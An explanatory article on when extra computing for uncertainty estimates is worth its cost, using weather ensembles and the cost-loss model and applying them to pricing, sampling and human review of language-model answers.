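# When Extra Computing for Uncertainty Estimates Pays for Itself

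## What is an uncertainty estimate, and what does it cost?

An uncertainty estimate is a number or a range that indicates how likely a forecast or an answer is to be wrong. Examples are a 70% chance of rain, or a temperature forecast of 18 to 24 degrees instead of just 21. Weather services have the longest experience with such estimates. In December 1992, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and its American counterpart began running their models many times for each forecast, from slightly different starting values, to see how much the results differed (Buizza, 2000, *Chaos and weather prediction*). Companies that deploy language models can similarly ask a model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. The extra runs cost money and take time, and they are worthwhile only if they help someone make a better decision.

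Extra runs of a forecast can show how far ahead it can be trusted. Buizza plots 33 forecasts of London's air temperature starting on 26 June 1995 and another 33 starting on 26 June 1994, each set computed from nearly identical initial conditions. The 1995 curves stay close together through day 10, while the 1994 curves have spread apart by day 3. Someone who received only one curve on each date would have had no sign that the 1995 forecast deserved far more trust a week ahead than the 1994 one.

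The difference arises because the atmosphere is chaotic. Measurements of its present state always contain small errors, which grow quickly from some starting states and slowly from others. The model adds more errors because it can only approximate clouds, turbulence and other small-scale processes. ECMWF's first ensemble varied the starting conditions but not the model, so every run shared the model's faults. Close agreement among runs is good evidence for a forecast, but shared faults can still make all the runs wrong.

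A set of runs like this is called an ensemble, and each run is a member. According to ECMWF's *Fact sheet*, the centre's ensemble has 51 members: a control forecast, which starts from the best available data, and 50 others with slight perturbations. A forecaster can estimate a probability by counting members. If 20 of the 51 include frost, the raw estimate is 39%.

Suppose a grower has to decide in the evening whether to cover a crop, and the single forecast for the morning is two degrees above freezing. On one evening, 3 of the 51 ensemble members predict frost, and on another, 20 do. The single forecast is the same both times, so a grower who follows it leaves the crop uncovered on both evenings. In *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, Richardson identifies risk as the missing information. The grower knows what a frost would destroy but not how probable it is. Given the probability, the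 grower can compare it with the cost of covering the crop divided by the loss from a frost (the cost-loss ratio), and may well cover the crop on the second evening only.

For language models, Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, give a definition that fits the weather case too. They score an answer's correctness from 0 to 1 and call one minus that score its unreliability, U. The ideal uncertainty estimate is then the expected unreliability given the available information I:

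u*(I) = E[U | I]

When an answer can only be right or wrong, this is the probability that it is wrong. The benefit of an estimate and the computing it requires depend mostly on I, the information the estimator uses. That may be only the question, part of an answer, a whole answer, or ten answers. More information can improve the estimate, but it usually takes more computing to produce.

### Calibration and discrimination

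Calibration, which meteorologists call reliability, is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecast is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. ECMWF's *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast* gives an example of poor calibration, in which rain is forecast with 100% probability but falls only 80% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher risk scores to cases that go wrong than to cases that go right. A forecast can have either property without the other.

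Suppose two forecasters give the chance of rain for each of 100 days, and it rains on 30 of them. Forecaster A says 30% every day. This is the base rate, the frequency of the event over all cases, so A is perfectly calibrated, but A's forecasts are useless for choosing which days to carry an umbrella. Forecaster B says 90% on 40 of the days and 20% on the other 60. It rains on 24 of the 40 (60%) and 6 of the 60 (10%). B is badly calibrated but, unlike A, separates the days when rain is more likely from those when it is less likely.

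B's fault is easier to correct. Anyone who has kept a record of B's forecasts can replace every 90% with 60% and every 20% with 10%. Relabelling doesn't help A, who has only ever used one number. *Forecast verification*, a reference site that meteorologists maintain, notes that a biased forecast may still discriminate well, and that calibration may then improve it. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1, so lower is better. A scores 0.21, B scores 0.192, and B after the correction scores 0.15.

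Language models can have the same problem. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly and attaches "80% sure" to every answer, its confidence is calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose which answers to check. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) warn that a method may be "well calibrated yet uninformative" and recommend judging methods on several measures.

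### Ways to get an estimate

The computing needed for a weather ensemble is roughly the number of members times the computing for one run, provided that all the members use the same grid. On a computer of fixed size, a centre that wants more members must use a coarser model or deliver the forecast later, when it is less useful. ECMWF also runs its model on past dates, which takes additional computing. ECMWF's *Medium Range Ensemble* explains that these re-forecasts provide the model climate with which users can compare the current forecast. Machine learning has reduced the computing needed for each run, but the total still grows with the number of members. ECMWF's AI-based ensemble has 50 members and runs every six hours. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* describes the runs as fast and computationally light, with room for much larger ensembles.

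With neural networks, developers can build an ensemble by training the same network several times from different random starting weights and then reading the uncertainty off the disagreement. Gillis and Trappenberg put the price of M such networks at M times the training, M times the memory and M times the computing for every later prediction; five is a common choice. The training bill arises once and the running bill arises with each query. If one training run costs T, one prediction costs c and the system will answer N queries in its lifetime, the extra cost per query is

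(M − 1) × (T/N + c)

T/N soon becomes negligible for a small image classifier that is heavily used, but even one additional training run may be infeasible for a large language model.

Some methods need less compute. Monte Carlo dropout trains one network and runs it repeatedly with random parts switched off, which multiplies the compute for running the network but not for training it. Other methods run the network once and estimate uncertainty from how far an input lies from the training data.

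For language models, people usually use repeated sampling instead. A model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers, and the share that agree with the most common one (self-consistency) serves as a confidence score. Free-text answers must first be grouped by meaning, often by a second model, which takes more computing. Zhu and colleagues report that generating R full answers takes about R times as much computing as generating one. OpenAI charges customers for the generated tokens (word fragments) in every answer, and its newer models don't support the setting for requesting several answers at once, so each sample needs its own call.

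The multiple can be well below R because the samples share a prompt. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, a question about a 10,000-token contract with a 500-token answer costs 8 cents to read and 2 cents to write, so ten separate calls would cost a dollar. But Anthropic lets customers store a processed prompt for five minutes at 1.25 times the input price, and Fable 5.2 then rereads it for $0.20 per million tokens. With that discount, the ten answers cost about 32 cents, a little over three times the price of one. The saving depends on a long prompt and a short answer. With a 500-token question and 10,000 tokens of output, ten samples cost about $4, almost exactly ten times as much as one.

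Asking the model how sure it is, a method called verbalized confidence, costs far less. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) divides verbalized confidence into numeric statements and hedging language. The method needs only one answer. On the contract, 50 tokens of extra instruction and 10 tokens of reply add less than a tenth of a cent, compared with about 22 cents for the nine extra samples. A deployer with access to the model's internal probabilities can instead compute the probability the model assigned to its own wording, which also needs only one answer.

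Zhu and colleagues reduce the computation further. One of their estimators stops partway through the answer, so generation takes proportionally less computation. Another is a small separate model that predicts the uncertainty from the question alone, before the language model writes anything.

The last method is a correction fitted to past errors, like the relabelling of forecaster B. For neural networks, a standard version is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a single number chosen using cases with known outcomes. This takes almost no computation to run, and the main expense is getting the known outcomes. A weather service finds out the next day whether it rained, but a law firm must pay a lawyer to determine which of the model's past answers were right. The correction also relies on future cases resembling the old ones, and when they no longer do, the firm needs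 new labels.

Past errors can supply an uncertainty estimate without an ensemble. If a centre's three-day forecasts have typically missed by two degrees, it can attach "give or take two degrees" to the next one. *Moment based methods for ensemble assessment and calibration* uses a year of temperature forecasts for Heathrow airport to look for the best way to combine past error statistics with the spread of the ensemble. In the London case, a simple error record for late June would give both forecasts the same range. The benefit of the additional ensemble runs is that they give the two forecasts different ranges.

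### Computing, delay and labour

The computing bill is the easiest part of the price to see. Delay follows a different pattern.

| Method | One-off cost | Cost per forecast or answer | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather ensemble of M members | Re-forecasts, repeated when the model changes | M runs | Little if members run side by side; up to M − 1 further runs if they queue |
| M separately trained networks | M training runs | M runs | As above |
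| K sampled answers | None | K answers, minus any saving on the shared prompt, plus the comparison | Wait for the slowest sample, then the comparison |
| Stated confidence | None | One answer and a few extra words | A moment |
| Correction fitted to past errors | Cases with known outcomes | Almost nothing | Almost none |

Accepting a delay can make the extra computing cheaper. Anthropic takes 50% off both input and output tokens for requests that customers submit in bulk for asynchronous processing. A firm that reviews contracts overnight can sample at half price and lose nothing by waiting. A customer in a live chat cannot wait that long. Even when the system samples answers side by side, it can compute the agreement score only after all of them are complete, so it must either hold the first answer until then or send it without a score.

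Someone then has to act on the estimate. Richardson recalls that early ensemble forecasts left users with the practical problem of reaching a decision from a range of possibilities. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models (2025)* names two things a system can do with a low-confidence answer: withhold it or call in a person. Withholding leaves the user without an answer, and review takes a person's time. If a model gives 10,000 answers a day and its uncertainty estimate flags 5% of them for review, then at three minutes each, the 500 flagged answers take 25 hours of work a day. The reviewers cost the same whether the flags came from ten samples or from a stated confidence, which takes almost no extra compute. If the estimate is poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, reviewers spend much of their time on answers that were right.

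### The test of net benefit

*Forecast verification* distinguishes a forecast's quality, or how closely it matches what happened, from its value, or how much it benefits someone making a decision. Only value can justify paying for an uncertainty estimate. An estimate is worth buying when the expected benefit from better decisions exceeds its extra cost, comparing it with the best cheaper estimate rather than with no estimate.

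In symbols, let V(e) be the expected benefit per case of deciding with estimate e, after paying for reviews and other action, and let K(e) be what the estimate itself costs in computing and delay. Let b be the cheaper alternative with the largest V(b) − K(b). It might be a stated confidence, a correction from old errors, or just the base rate. Then e is worth buying if

V(e) − V(b) > K(e) − K(b)

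The choice of b matters. Suppose that on the contracts a stated confidence prevents 50 cents' worth of mistakes per contract, at a cost of a tenth of a cent, and that ten samples prevent 60 cents' worth at an extra cost of 22 cents. Sampling is worthwhile compared with no estimate, but compared with the stated confidence it prevents only another 10 cents' worth of mistakes for nearly 22 cents more, so the deployer should not use it. Meteorologists similarly measure a forecast's skill against the long-term average or "no change from today", because random guessing is usually too weak a baseline. Gillis and Trappenberg ask for comparisons at matched computing because much of the apparent advantage of ensembles of networks comes from the additional training they receive.

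V is also harder to obtain than K. A price list gives most of K in advance, but estimating V takes a trial on cases with known outcomes and a rough estimate of what a mistake costs. The cost of a mistake can by itself change whether sampling is worth paying for. If each mistake in the contracts cost three times as much and the estimates caught the same ones, sampling would bring in another 30 cents per contract, which would justify the 22 cents.

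## How does a decision turn a probability into money?

Meteorologists estimate the value of forecasts with the cost-loss model, which reduces a decision to one choice (protect or don't) and one uncertain event. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces the model to Anders Ångström's 1922 article on weather warnings. Allan Murphy of Oregon State University later developed much of the theory. In 1966 he linked the model to the scoring of probability forecasts, and in 1977 he used it to compare probabilities with yes/no forecasts and base rates. ECMWF adopted the model in the late 1990s, when Richardson and Tim Palmer wanted to explain ensembles to users who found the standard scores hard to follow. Richardson's measure of relative value, which this section derives, dates from that time and appears in the 1998 ECMWF memorandum *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF Ensemble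 Prediction System* and in a 2000 journal paper with the same title.

### Four outcomes

Suppose the grower can cover the crop for $50, and a frost on an uncovered crop destroys $1,000 worth of it. Assume for now that the cover saves everything. The $50 is the cost C, the $1,000 is the loss L, and there are four possible outcomes:

| | Frost | No frost |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the crop | C = $50 | C = $50 |
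| Leave it uncovered | L = $1,000 | $0 |

If C were larger than L, covering would never make sense, so the ratio C/L lies between 0 and 1. The grower also needs the base rate o, the share of nights with frost, which in this example is 5%, or 50 nights in 1,000.

A grower who covers the crop every night pays C, or $50 a night. One who never covers it loses $1,000 on 5% of nights, for an average of oL, also $50 a night. Someone who knows only the base rate can do no better than the cheaper of these two policies, min(C, oL), which is $50 here. With perfect forecasts, the grower would pay for the cover only on the 5% of nights when frost was coming, for an average of oC, or $2.50 a night.

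Now give the grower an imperfect yes/no forecast. Over 1,000 nights it correctly predicts 30 of the 50 frosts, a hit rate H of 0.6. It also predicts frost on 95 of the 950 frost-free nights, a false-alarm rate F of 0.1. The grower covers the crop on 125 nights for $6,250 and loses $20,000 in the other 20 frosts. That averages $26.25 a night, a saving of $23.75 over either fixed policy. In general the average expense with a forecast is

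E = C × [oH + (1 − o)F] + L × o(1 − H)

The first term is the bill for protecting, whether or not the frost arrives, and the second is the damage from missed frosts.

### When to act

A probability forecast leaves the grower to decide how high a probability is high enough. Consider only the nights when the chance of frost is q. Covering the crop costs C on each of them. Leaving it uncovered costs L on a fraction q of them, or qL on average. Covering is therefore cheaper when C < qL, which means

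q > C/L

Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, express the rule in terms of risk, which they define as probability times damage. Acting is worthwhile when the risk exceeds the cost of acting, which for this grower means when the probability of frost is above 5%. If 3 of 51 ensemble members predict frost, the raw probability is 5.9%, so it is just worth covering the crop. If covering cost $200, the threshold would be 20%, and the grower would leave the crop uncovered when 3 members predicted frost but cover it when 20 did.

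The threshold for acting on a frost forecast depends on the user's cost-loss ratio, so it can be well below 50%. Richardson's *Obtaining economic value from the EPS* compares thresholds using forecasts from ECMWF's ensemble, then called the EPS, of unusually warm air over Europe six days ahead in early 1998. A user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 who acted at a probability of 10% or more obtained 40% of the saving available from perfect forecasts. If the same user waited until the probability passed 50%, the forecasts saved nothing.

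The rule also assumes calibrated probabilities. In the previous section, it rained on only 10% of the days that Forecaster B labelled "20%". Suppose a market trader can pay $15 a day for a tent that prevents $100 of rain damage, so the threshold is 15%. All of B's forecasts exceed this, so the trader rents the tent on all 100 days for $1,500, the same as without a forecast. If the "20%" days are relabelled as 10%, the trader rents it only on the 40 days with a 60% chance of rain. Rent then costs $600, and rain damage on six of the other 60 days costs another $600, so the correction saves an average of $3 a day without another run of any model.

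If the probabilities are calibrated and the user acts at the right threshold, a forecast cannot raise the average expense. Each day the user pays, on average, the smaller of C and qL. A user without the forecast must take the same action every day, which costs at least as much on average. The two users pay the same on average when every q falls on the same side of C/L, because the forecast then never changes the action.

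### Relative value

Richardson's relative value V expresses the saving from a forecast as a share of the saving from perfect forecasts:

V = (expense with base rate only − expense with the forecast) / (expense with base rate only − expense with perfect forecasts)

So V is a fraction here, unlike the dollar benefit V(e) in the test of net benefit. Perfect forecasts score 1, and forecasting the base rate scores 0. The grower's yes/no forecast saves $23.75 of a possible $47.50, so its V is 0.5. When V is negative, the user would do better to ignore the forecast.

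Dividing every expense by L and writing α for C/L gives Richardson's general formula for a yes/no forecast:

V = [min(α, o) − Fα(1 − o) + Ho(1 − α) − o] / [min(α, o) − oα]

It is easier to interpret after some rearranging. Let r be the odds of the event, o/(1 − o), divided by the odds that correspond to the user's ratio, α/(1 − α). Then

V = 1 − F − (1 − H) × r, when C/L is at or below o

V = H − F/r, when C/L is at or above o

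When C/L equals o, r is 1 and both lines give V = H − F. Misses (1 − H) count for more when C/L is below o, where r is greater than 1, and false alarms count for more when C/L is above o, where r is less than 1. V therefore falls on both sides of o, and H − F is the most any user can get from the forecast. The peak is at C/L = o because always protecting and never protecting cost the same there, so the base rate doesn't help the user choose between them.

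By the same formulas, a user gains from the forecasts (V is positive) only if the user's ratio lies between the frequency of the event after a "no" forecast and its frequency after a "yes". The grower saw frost on 20 of the 875 nights with a "no" (2.3%) and on 30 of the 125 with a "yes" (24%). A neighbour with a ratio of 0.3, which is above this range, would do better to leave the crop uncovered even when the forecast is for frost.

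### A winter on the M62

*The Quality and Value of Road Weather Forecasts* (Thornes, 2002) evaluates forecasts for a site on the M62 motorway between Leeds and Hull, on 77 nights in the winter of 1995/96 when the road surface fell to 5 degrees or below. The Met Office predicted 29 of the 33 frosts and gave 6 false alarms. Thornes assumes that salting the roads costs a local authority £20,000 a night and that failing to salt before a frost costs £160,000, so the cost-loss ratio is 0.125.

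| Policy | Cost for the winter |
|---|---|
| Never salt | £5.28 million |
| Salt on all 77 nights | £1.54 million |
| Follow the forecasts | £1.34 million |
| Follow perfect forecasts | £0.66 million |

The forecasts saved £0.2 million of a possible £0.88 million, so V is 0.23. That is low for forecasts that were right on 87% of nights and had an H − F of 0.74. Frost occurred on 4 of the 42 nights with a "no" forecast, or 9.5%, so the authority's ratio of 12.5% is barely inside the range where the forecasts help. The four missed frosts cost £640,000, while the six nights of unnecessary salting cost £120,000. Preventing the four misses would have saved £560,000 after paying for the salt, enough to cover 28 more false alarms. An authority like this one needs forecasters to warn of frost much more readily, or to give it the probability and let it apply its own threshold.

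V also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the forecaster, such as which nights to count. Thornes calculates that counting all 151 nights of the winter would raise V from 0.23 to 0.71. The additional nights were too warm for frost, and correct forecasts on them look valuable compared with salting every night. But engineers would not have salted on most of those nights anyway, so the higher figure overstates what the forecasts contributed.

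The choice of baseline has a similar effect. Thornes lists values of V that rise with the cost-loss ratio, reaching 0.86 at a ratio of 1. They keep rising because Thornes uses salting every night as the baseline for every user, even those for whom never salting would be cheaper. Against the cheaper policy for each user, V for the same forecasts peaks at 0.74 at a ratio of 0.43 and falls to 0.15 at a ratio of 0.8, where Thornes lists 0.84.

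### What ratios do people face?

Richardson collected the few cost-loss ratios that researchers had estimated for real decisions. They are 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. A raisin producer with a ratio of 0.03 should protect the fruit once the chance of rain reaches 3%, because the loss from rain is 33 times the cost of protection. All four ratios are far below one half, and Richardson adds that low ratios are also more likely than high ones on general economic grounds. Four activities are weak evidence for a general rule, though, and researchers may seldom study people whose ratios are high.

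Many users don't know their ratio. Gerlee, Lundh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation*, apply the model to health authorities deciding whether to prepare for a severe influenza season. They think an authority can't find its exact ratio but could estimate the ratio's parts. C includes advertising, extra vaccine doses and staff time. L includes hospital stays, lost wages and damage to patients' health, which has to be converted into money through a health-economic analysis. A rough estimate is often enough, because the decision depends only on whether the probability is above or below the threshold. For example, an authority that can place its ratio between 0.05 and 0.15 knows that a 30% chance of a severe season justifies preparing.

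### Skill scores and value

Since V differs from user to user, it is tempting to replace it with a single score for the forecast. The most common choice is the Brier skill score, which measures how far a forecast reduces the Brier score below that of the base rate:

Brier skill score = 1 − (Brier score of the forecast) / (Brier score of the base rate)

Palmer and Richardson credit Murphy's 1966 paper with showing that this score has an economic meaning. Imagine one user at every cost-loss ratio from 0 to 1, spread evenly, each with a loss of 1. The forecast probability is p, and the outcome x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Users whose ratio is below p protect themselves and pay their own C. The rest don't protect and pay x. Adding up all the bills gives

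p²/2 + x(1 − p) = (p − x)²/2 + x/2

The last term, x/2, is what the same users would have paid with perfect forecasts. The rest of their expense was avoidable. It equals half the squared error of the probability, or half the Brier score when averaged over many cases. The same calculation for a forecast that always gives the base rate yields the total that all these users could have saved. The Brier skill score is the fraction of that total they did save.

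The Brier skill score is an average of V over all ratios, weighted by how much each user stands to save. Palmer and Richardson describe it slightly loosely as the average of V over all ratios. For forecaster B after correction, the Brier skill score is 1 − 0.15/0.21, or 0.29, while the plain average of V is only 0.18. The plain average counts users at the extremes as heavily as everyone else, even though they have little to gain from any forecast.

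The greater problem is the assumption that users' ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. That would put half of users above 0.5, but none of the ratios Richardson collected is above 0.125. In Richardson's example of ensemble forecasts of more than 20 mm of rain in a day, the event has a base rate of 0.02. Users with ratios near 0.02, such as orchards and raisin producers, can obtain about 60% of the saving from perfect forecasts, even though a Brier skill score of 0.06 makes the forecasts look nearly worthless.

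Another score, AUROC, gives the opposite impression. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case in which the event happens gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen case in which it doesn't. Rescaled so that guessing scores 0, it is 0.65 for the same rain forecasts. For a yes/no forecast, the rescaled score equals H − F, the value to the best-placed user. For probability forecasts, it is somewhat higher than any user's value. Richardson suggests reading the Brier skill score as a lower bound on the forecasts' value and the rescaled AUROC as an upper bound. These bounds apply to the overall value for a population of users with mostly low ratios, so the value to a particular user can still be below both.

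In a newer example, Gerlee and colleagues calculated V for the decision to prepare for a severe influenza season, using forecasts from FluSight, a contest run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They found no clear relationship between a model's value and its place in the contest's original ranking. One model, CU-BMA, had an average V of 0.47 over ratios from 0.05 to 0.95. Five of the seven models they compared had negative averages, the lowest being −2.60.

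Those averages depend on very few events, since only one of the seven seasons with a CU-BMA forecast was severe. CU-BMA gave that season a probability of 0.545 and no other season more than 0.385. An authority with a ratio of 0.5 would have prepared only in the severe season, for a V of 1. At a ratio of 0.6 it would never have prepared, and neither would an authority that went by the base rate, so V is 0. If a model gave severe seasons such low probabilities that an authority with a ratio of 0.05 never prepared, missing the one severe season would lower V to about −2.2, because preparing every year would have cost so little. The average weights all ratios equally, whatever the possible savings, so a few such ratios can dominate it.

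Gerlee and colleagues also explain how two forecasts with equal scores can differ in value. Suppose that one overpredicts the peak of the season by some amount, the other underpredicts it by the same amount, and only the first leads the authority to prepare. If the true probability of a severe season is p, following the first costs C and following the second costs pL on average. The difference is

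C − pL = L × (C/L − p)

Under the assumed normal distributions, standard scores give the two errors the same penalty. For an authority with a ratio below p, the overprediction costs less, and the difference is proportional to the loss.

### Partial protection and aversion to risk

Laugesen (2023) objects that relative value covers only yes/no decisions by users who don't mind risk. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* extends the basic model to include losses that build on one another and users who lose trust after repeated false alarms, but its results are highly sensitive to the assumptions about compounding. Adding incomplete protection and risk aversion to the basic model requires only small changes to the formulas.

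Covers don't save every plant, and a reviewer doesn't catch every wrong answer. Richardson's general version allows a different expense for each of the four outcomes. The threshold then becomes

threshold = (cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Each cost here is how much more expensive the wrong action is than the right one. In the basic model, a false alarm wastes C and a miss costs L − C more than protecting would have, so the threshold is again C/L. If protection prevents only part of the loss, an amount b, the threshold is C/b. A cover that saves $600 of the $1,000 crop raises the grower's threshold from 5% to 8.3%. The formula for V stays the same, with C/b in place of C/L.

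Aversion to risk lowers the threshold. The grower can easily pay $50 on many nights, but a single loss of $1,000 may be hard to absorb. Matte, Boucher and colleagues (2017), in *Moving beyond the cost–loss ratio*, represent this with a standard function from economics in which a number A measures the strength of the aversion. With full protection, the user should act when

q ≥ (exp(A × C) − 1) / (exp(A × L) − 1)

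As A approaches zero, the right-hand side approaches C/L. If A is 0.001 per dollar, the grower would pay up to about $620 to escape a fifty-fifty chance of losing $1,000, while someone indifferent to risk would pay at most $500. The threshold for covering the crop falls from 5% to 3%, and at A = 0.002 it falls to 1.6%. The threshold depends on the size of the loss as well as the ratio C/L. For a cost of half a cent and a loss of ten cents, the same grower's threshold is 5% to three decimal places.

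People who cannot put a price on an outcome can still find their threshold. Richardson suggests offering them a hypothetical choice between a certain outcome and a gamble that gives either the best or the worst one. For the grower, the certain outcome is paying for the cover and the gamble is leaving the crop exposed. The threshold is the chance of frost at which the grower finds the two equally acceptable.

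Greater caution can make a forecast more or less useful to a user, because it lowers the threshold for protecting. If the user's ratio is above the base rate, lowering the threshold brings it closer to that rate, and the forecast can become more useful. A user whose ratio is already below the base rate moves further from it and may end up protecting every time. *A flexible approach for evaluating the value of probabilistic forecasts* (Laugesen, Thyer and colleagues, 2022) examined streamflow forecasts for several kinds of decision and also found that risk aversion had a mixed effect on value.

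Matte and colleagues found that risk aversion could reverse the ranking of forecasts. They compared two ensembles for the flood-prone Montmorency River in Quebec with a simpler forecast that attached past error statistics to a single run. The ensembles scored better on a standard measure of quality, but the simpler forecast was worth more to highly risk-averse users. Such users respond to the worst members of an ensemble, and these ensembles too often included floods that never came, so the users spent money unnecessarily. The simpler forecast also predicted floods too often, but less often than the ensembles did. Matte and colleagues expect statistical correction to make the forecasts more valuable.

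### The break-even price

Converting V back into money requires one multiplication. Palmer and Richardson illustrate it with a hypothetical: if perfect forecasts would save the European economy €100 billion, forecasts with an overall value of 0.2 would save €20 billion. For a single user, the saving from perfect forecasts is min(C, oL) − oC per decision. If a better estimate raises V by dV, the most the user should pay for it per decision is

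dV × L × [min(C/L, o) − o × C/L]

For the grower, o and C/L are both 0.05, so the bracket is 0.05 − 0.0025 = 0.0475. Suppose a larger ensemble raises the hit rate from 0.6 to 0.8 and leaves the false-alarm rate at 0.1. Because C/L equals o, V is H − F, which rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The improvement is worth 0.2 × $1,000 × 0.0475, or $9.50 a night. A direct count gives the same result. Over 1,000 nights, the grower avoids ten more losses of $1,000 and pays for ten more covers at $50, for a net gain of $9,500.

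If the stakes were ten thousand times smaller, a mistake would cost ten cents and preventing it would cost half a cent. The ratio, the threshold and V would stay the same, and the user should act on exactly the same forecasts, but the improvement would be worth only 0.095 cents per decision. So even when the ratio allows information to change the action, the stake may be too small for the change to cover the cost of the information.

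| Base rate o | C/L | Saving from perfect forecasts, L = $1,000 | Value of dV = 0.2, L = $1,000 | Value of dV = 0.2, L = $0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | $47.50 | $9.50 | 0.095 cents |
| 5% | 0.01 | $9.50 | $1.90 | 0.019 cents |
| 5% | 0.50 | $25.00 | $5.00 | 0.050 cents |
| 1% | 0.05 | $9.50 | $1.90 | 0.019 cents |
| 30% | 0.05 | $35.00 | $7.00 | 0.070 cents |

The table holds dV at 0.2 for comparison, but a real improvement would differ from row to row because V depends on the ratio and the base rate. A gain measured for users near the peak will usually overstate the gain for anyone else. dV also has to be the improvement over the best cheaper estimate, as in the test of net benefit.

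Deployers of language models can use the formula in reverse to find how expensive a mistake must be for an estimate to pay for itself. In the contract example, nine extra samples cost about 22 cents. If 5% of answers are wrong, C/L is 0.05 and the samples raise V by 0.2, they break even when a wrong answer costs 0.22/0.0095, or about $23. If a wrong answer costs only ten cents, the samples cannot pay for themselves. The bracket is at most 0.25, when o and C/L are both one half, so even a perfect estimate would be worth no more than 2.5 cents. Asking the model for its confidence costs about 0.08 cents, which would just pay for itself on ten-cent mistakes if it also raised V by 0.2, with the same error rate and C/L as before.

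A very large potential loss doesn't by itself justify an expensive estimate. Suppose the grower's crop is worth $1 million and the cover still costs $50. Perfect forecasts would save $47.50 a night, the same as for the $1,000 crop, because without them the grower would cover the crop every night. Once L exceeds C/o, better information can save only the cost of unnecessary protection. Incomplete protection also reduces how much an estimate is worth. When the cover saves only $600 of a $1,000 crop, b replaces L in the formula, and the same gain of 0.2 is worth $5.50 a night instead of $9.50.

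## When does an uncertainty estimate change no decision?

An uncertainty estimate is worth nothing to someone who will take the same action whatever the result. The general measure of an estimate's worth is the value of information, the average saving a user can expect from learning something before acting. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer covered it in their 1961 textbook, *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*. In 1966 Ronald Howard used it to calculate what a construction company should pay to learn its competitors' lowest bid before submitting its own.

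Let x be the unknown fact (say, whether an answer is wrong), a the action, and s the result of the estimate (say, a flag or no flag). Then

value of information = min over a of E[cost(a, x)] − E[ min over a of E[cost(a, x) | s] ]

The first term is the average expense when someone must choose one action without seeing s. The second is the average expense when they see s first and pick the best action for that result. If the same action is best for every s, the two terms are equal and the value is zero. De Lara and Gossner (2019) prove the converse in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, showing that the value is zero only if some action that was best beforehand is still best after every possible result.

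When s reveals x completely, the formula gives the expected value of perfect information. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* describes this value as an upper bound on what any new information can be worth. In the cost-loss model, it is the saving from perfect forecasts, min(C, oL) − oC per decision. A deployer can calculate it before buying any estimate and reject those that cost more.

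### Three users of one estimate

Suppose a language model gets 5% of its answers wrong, and a human reviewer charges $2 per answer and corrects every error. An uncertainty estimate flags 70% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it flags 35 of the 50 wrong ones and 95 of the 950 right ones. So about 27% of the flagged answers are wrong, compared with 1.7% of the unflagged ones (15 of 870).

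Three businesses use this model. An uncorrected error costs a quiz app $0.20, an online shop $20 and a customs broker $2,000. The table gives the average expense per answer, excluding the cost of the estimate.

| | Quiz app | Online shop | Customs broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | $0.01 | $1.00 | $100.00 |
| Review everything | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Review flagged answers only | $0.26 | $0.56 | $30.26 |
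| Value of the estimate | $0 | $0.44 | $0 |
| Value of perfect information | $0 | $0.90 | $1.90 |

The quiz app should never pay for a review, because $2 is more than any error costs. Even a complete list of its wrong answers would be worth nothing to it. The shop should review an answer when the chance of an error is above 10%. Without the estimate, it would review nothing and lose $1.00 an answer. With the estimate, it spends $0.26 an answer on reviewing flagged answers and loses $0.30 to the remaining errors, so it can pay up to $0.44 an answer for the estimate. The nine extra samples in the contract example cost about 22 cents, so they would be worth buying here if they flagged errors this well and no cheaper method did.

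The broker has a hundred times as much at stake as the shop. Even an unflagged answer has a 1.7% chance of being wrong, which is an expected loss of $34, so a $2 check is worthwhile. The broker therefore reviews every answer, with or without the estimate.

A better estimate could change that. The broker can safely skip unflagged answers only if fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them are wrong. With the false-alarm rate still at 10% and a hit rate of H, the condition is

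0.05(1 − H) / [0.05(1 − H) + 0.95 × 0.9] < 0.001

which requires H to be above 98.3%. Even an estimate that caught every error would save the broker only $1.71 an answer. For the original estimate, the flags are worth something only when an error costs between $7.43 and $116. Their value peaks at $1.14 an answer when an error costs $40, which makes C/L equal to the 5% error rate.

The broker would also need good evidence that the hit rate was high enough. To be 95% confident that it was above 98.3%, the broker would need about 174 known errors, and the estimate would have to have flagged all of them. At an error rate of 5%, finding that many errors takes about 3,500 reviewed answers. The broker is reviewing every answer anyway, so building this record requires little beyond running the estimate. Other users may have no such record. *Value of Partial Information* (Eichberger and Pasichnichenko,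 2025) notes that the standard theory assumes users know exactly how their signals arise, when often they know this only in part.

Doctors face the broker's problem when they decide whether to order a test. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, on rural Burkina Faso, advises against testing when the result would not change the final decision. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* gives Pauker and Kassirer's general rule that a doctor should neither test nor treat when the probability of disease is below a lower threshold, and should treat without testing when it is above an upper one. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* gives an example from Uganda, where doctors use a test called Xpert on HIV patients who may have tuberculosis. If tuberculosis is likely enough before the test, treatment is still the right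 choice after a negative result, so the test is unnecessary.

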